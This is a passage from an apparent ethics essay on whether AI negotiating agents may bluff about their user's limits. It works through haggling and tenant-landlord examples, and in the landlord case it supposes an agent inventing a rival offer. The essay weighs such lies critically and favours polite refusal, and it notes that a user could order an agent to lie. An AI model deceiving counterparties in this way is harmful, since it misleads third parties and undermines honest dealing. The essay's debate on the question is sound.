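Rowan would probably break no law by telling Celine himself that $70 was his limit, and many people would see nothing wrong with it. It seems unfair for him to lose this option by using an agent. People who are shy or bad at haggling may gain the most from agents, and banning agents from bluffing would deny them a tactic that confident hagglers use freely. A large company could also keep human negotiators who bluff, while its customers rely on agents that aren't allowed to.

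People have a better excuse for bluffing than software does, though. Someone asked directly about their limit may give it away by hesitating, and a quick lie can be the easiest way to protect it. Strudler's defence of bluffing rests partly on this need for protection. Software can give the same polite refusal whatever the limit is, so lying is less necessary. Rowan can also still write to Celine himself and take responsibility for what he says.

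It is fair to complain that a company with human negotiators could still bluff, and an agent's ability to refuse politely doesn't resolve that complaint. A marketplace could resolve it by applying one rule to all traders, whether or not they use an agent. It could also allow bluffing where both sides have openly agreed that stated limits mean nothing. If two experienced traders choose those terms, a false limit doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

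### If the weak need to bluff the strong

Suppose a tenant is renewing her lease with a landlord who owns most of the flats in town. She pays $1,000 a month and would pay up to $1,200, because moving would mean a new school for her children. The landlord's agent asks her agent whether she has found another flat. She hasn't, and if the landlord finds out, he will raise the rent by $200.

Her agent can decline to answer, but tenants who have found another flat usually say so, so silence suggests that she hasn't. A lie could save her $2,400 a year, and the landlord would lose only the chance to exploit her children's schooling. This objection is stronger than the other two because it shows that silence doesn't always protect the user.

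But the landlord could use the same permission. His agent could invent a $1,150 offer from another family for her flat, and she would have no way to check. He could check her story much more easily, since he knows which of his own flats are empty. A general licence to bluff might well help him more than her. An agent also can't lie only on behalf of weak users, because it often has only the user's word for who is weak.

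Her lie would affect other tenants too. Suppose 30 tenants in every 100 really have found another flat. If the other 70 say they have too, the landlord learns nothing from the claim, and the 30 can no longer use it to persuade him to lower the rent.

Other measures could protect her without these effects. If one model represents many tenants, its developer could have it decline to discuss any tenant's alternatives, so that silence would no longer single out those who have no other flat. Tenants who do have one would lose some bargaining power, but protecting the rest may justify that loss. The tenants could also bargain together, or the law could limit the increase.

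Where none of this exists, an honest agent will sometimes leave a vulnerable person worse off than a dishonest one would. Many people would excuse the tenant if she lied herself, probably rightly. Under OpenAI's rule she could also order her agent to lie, but the landlord could give his agent the same order.
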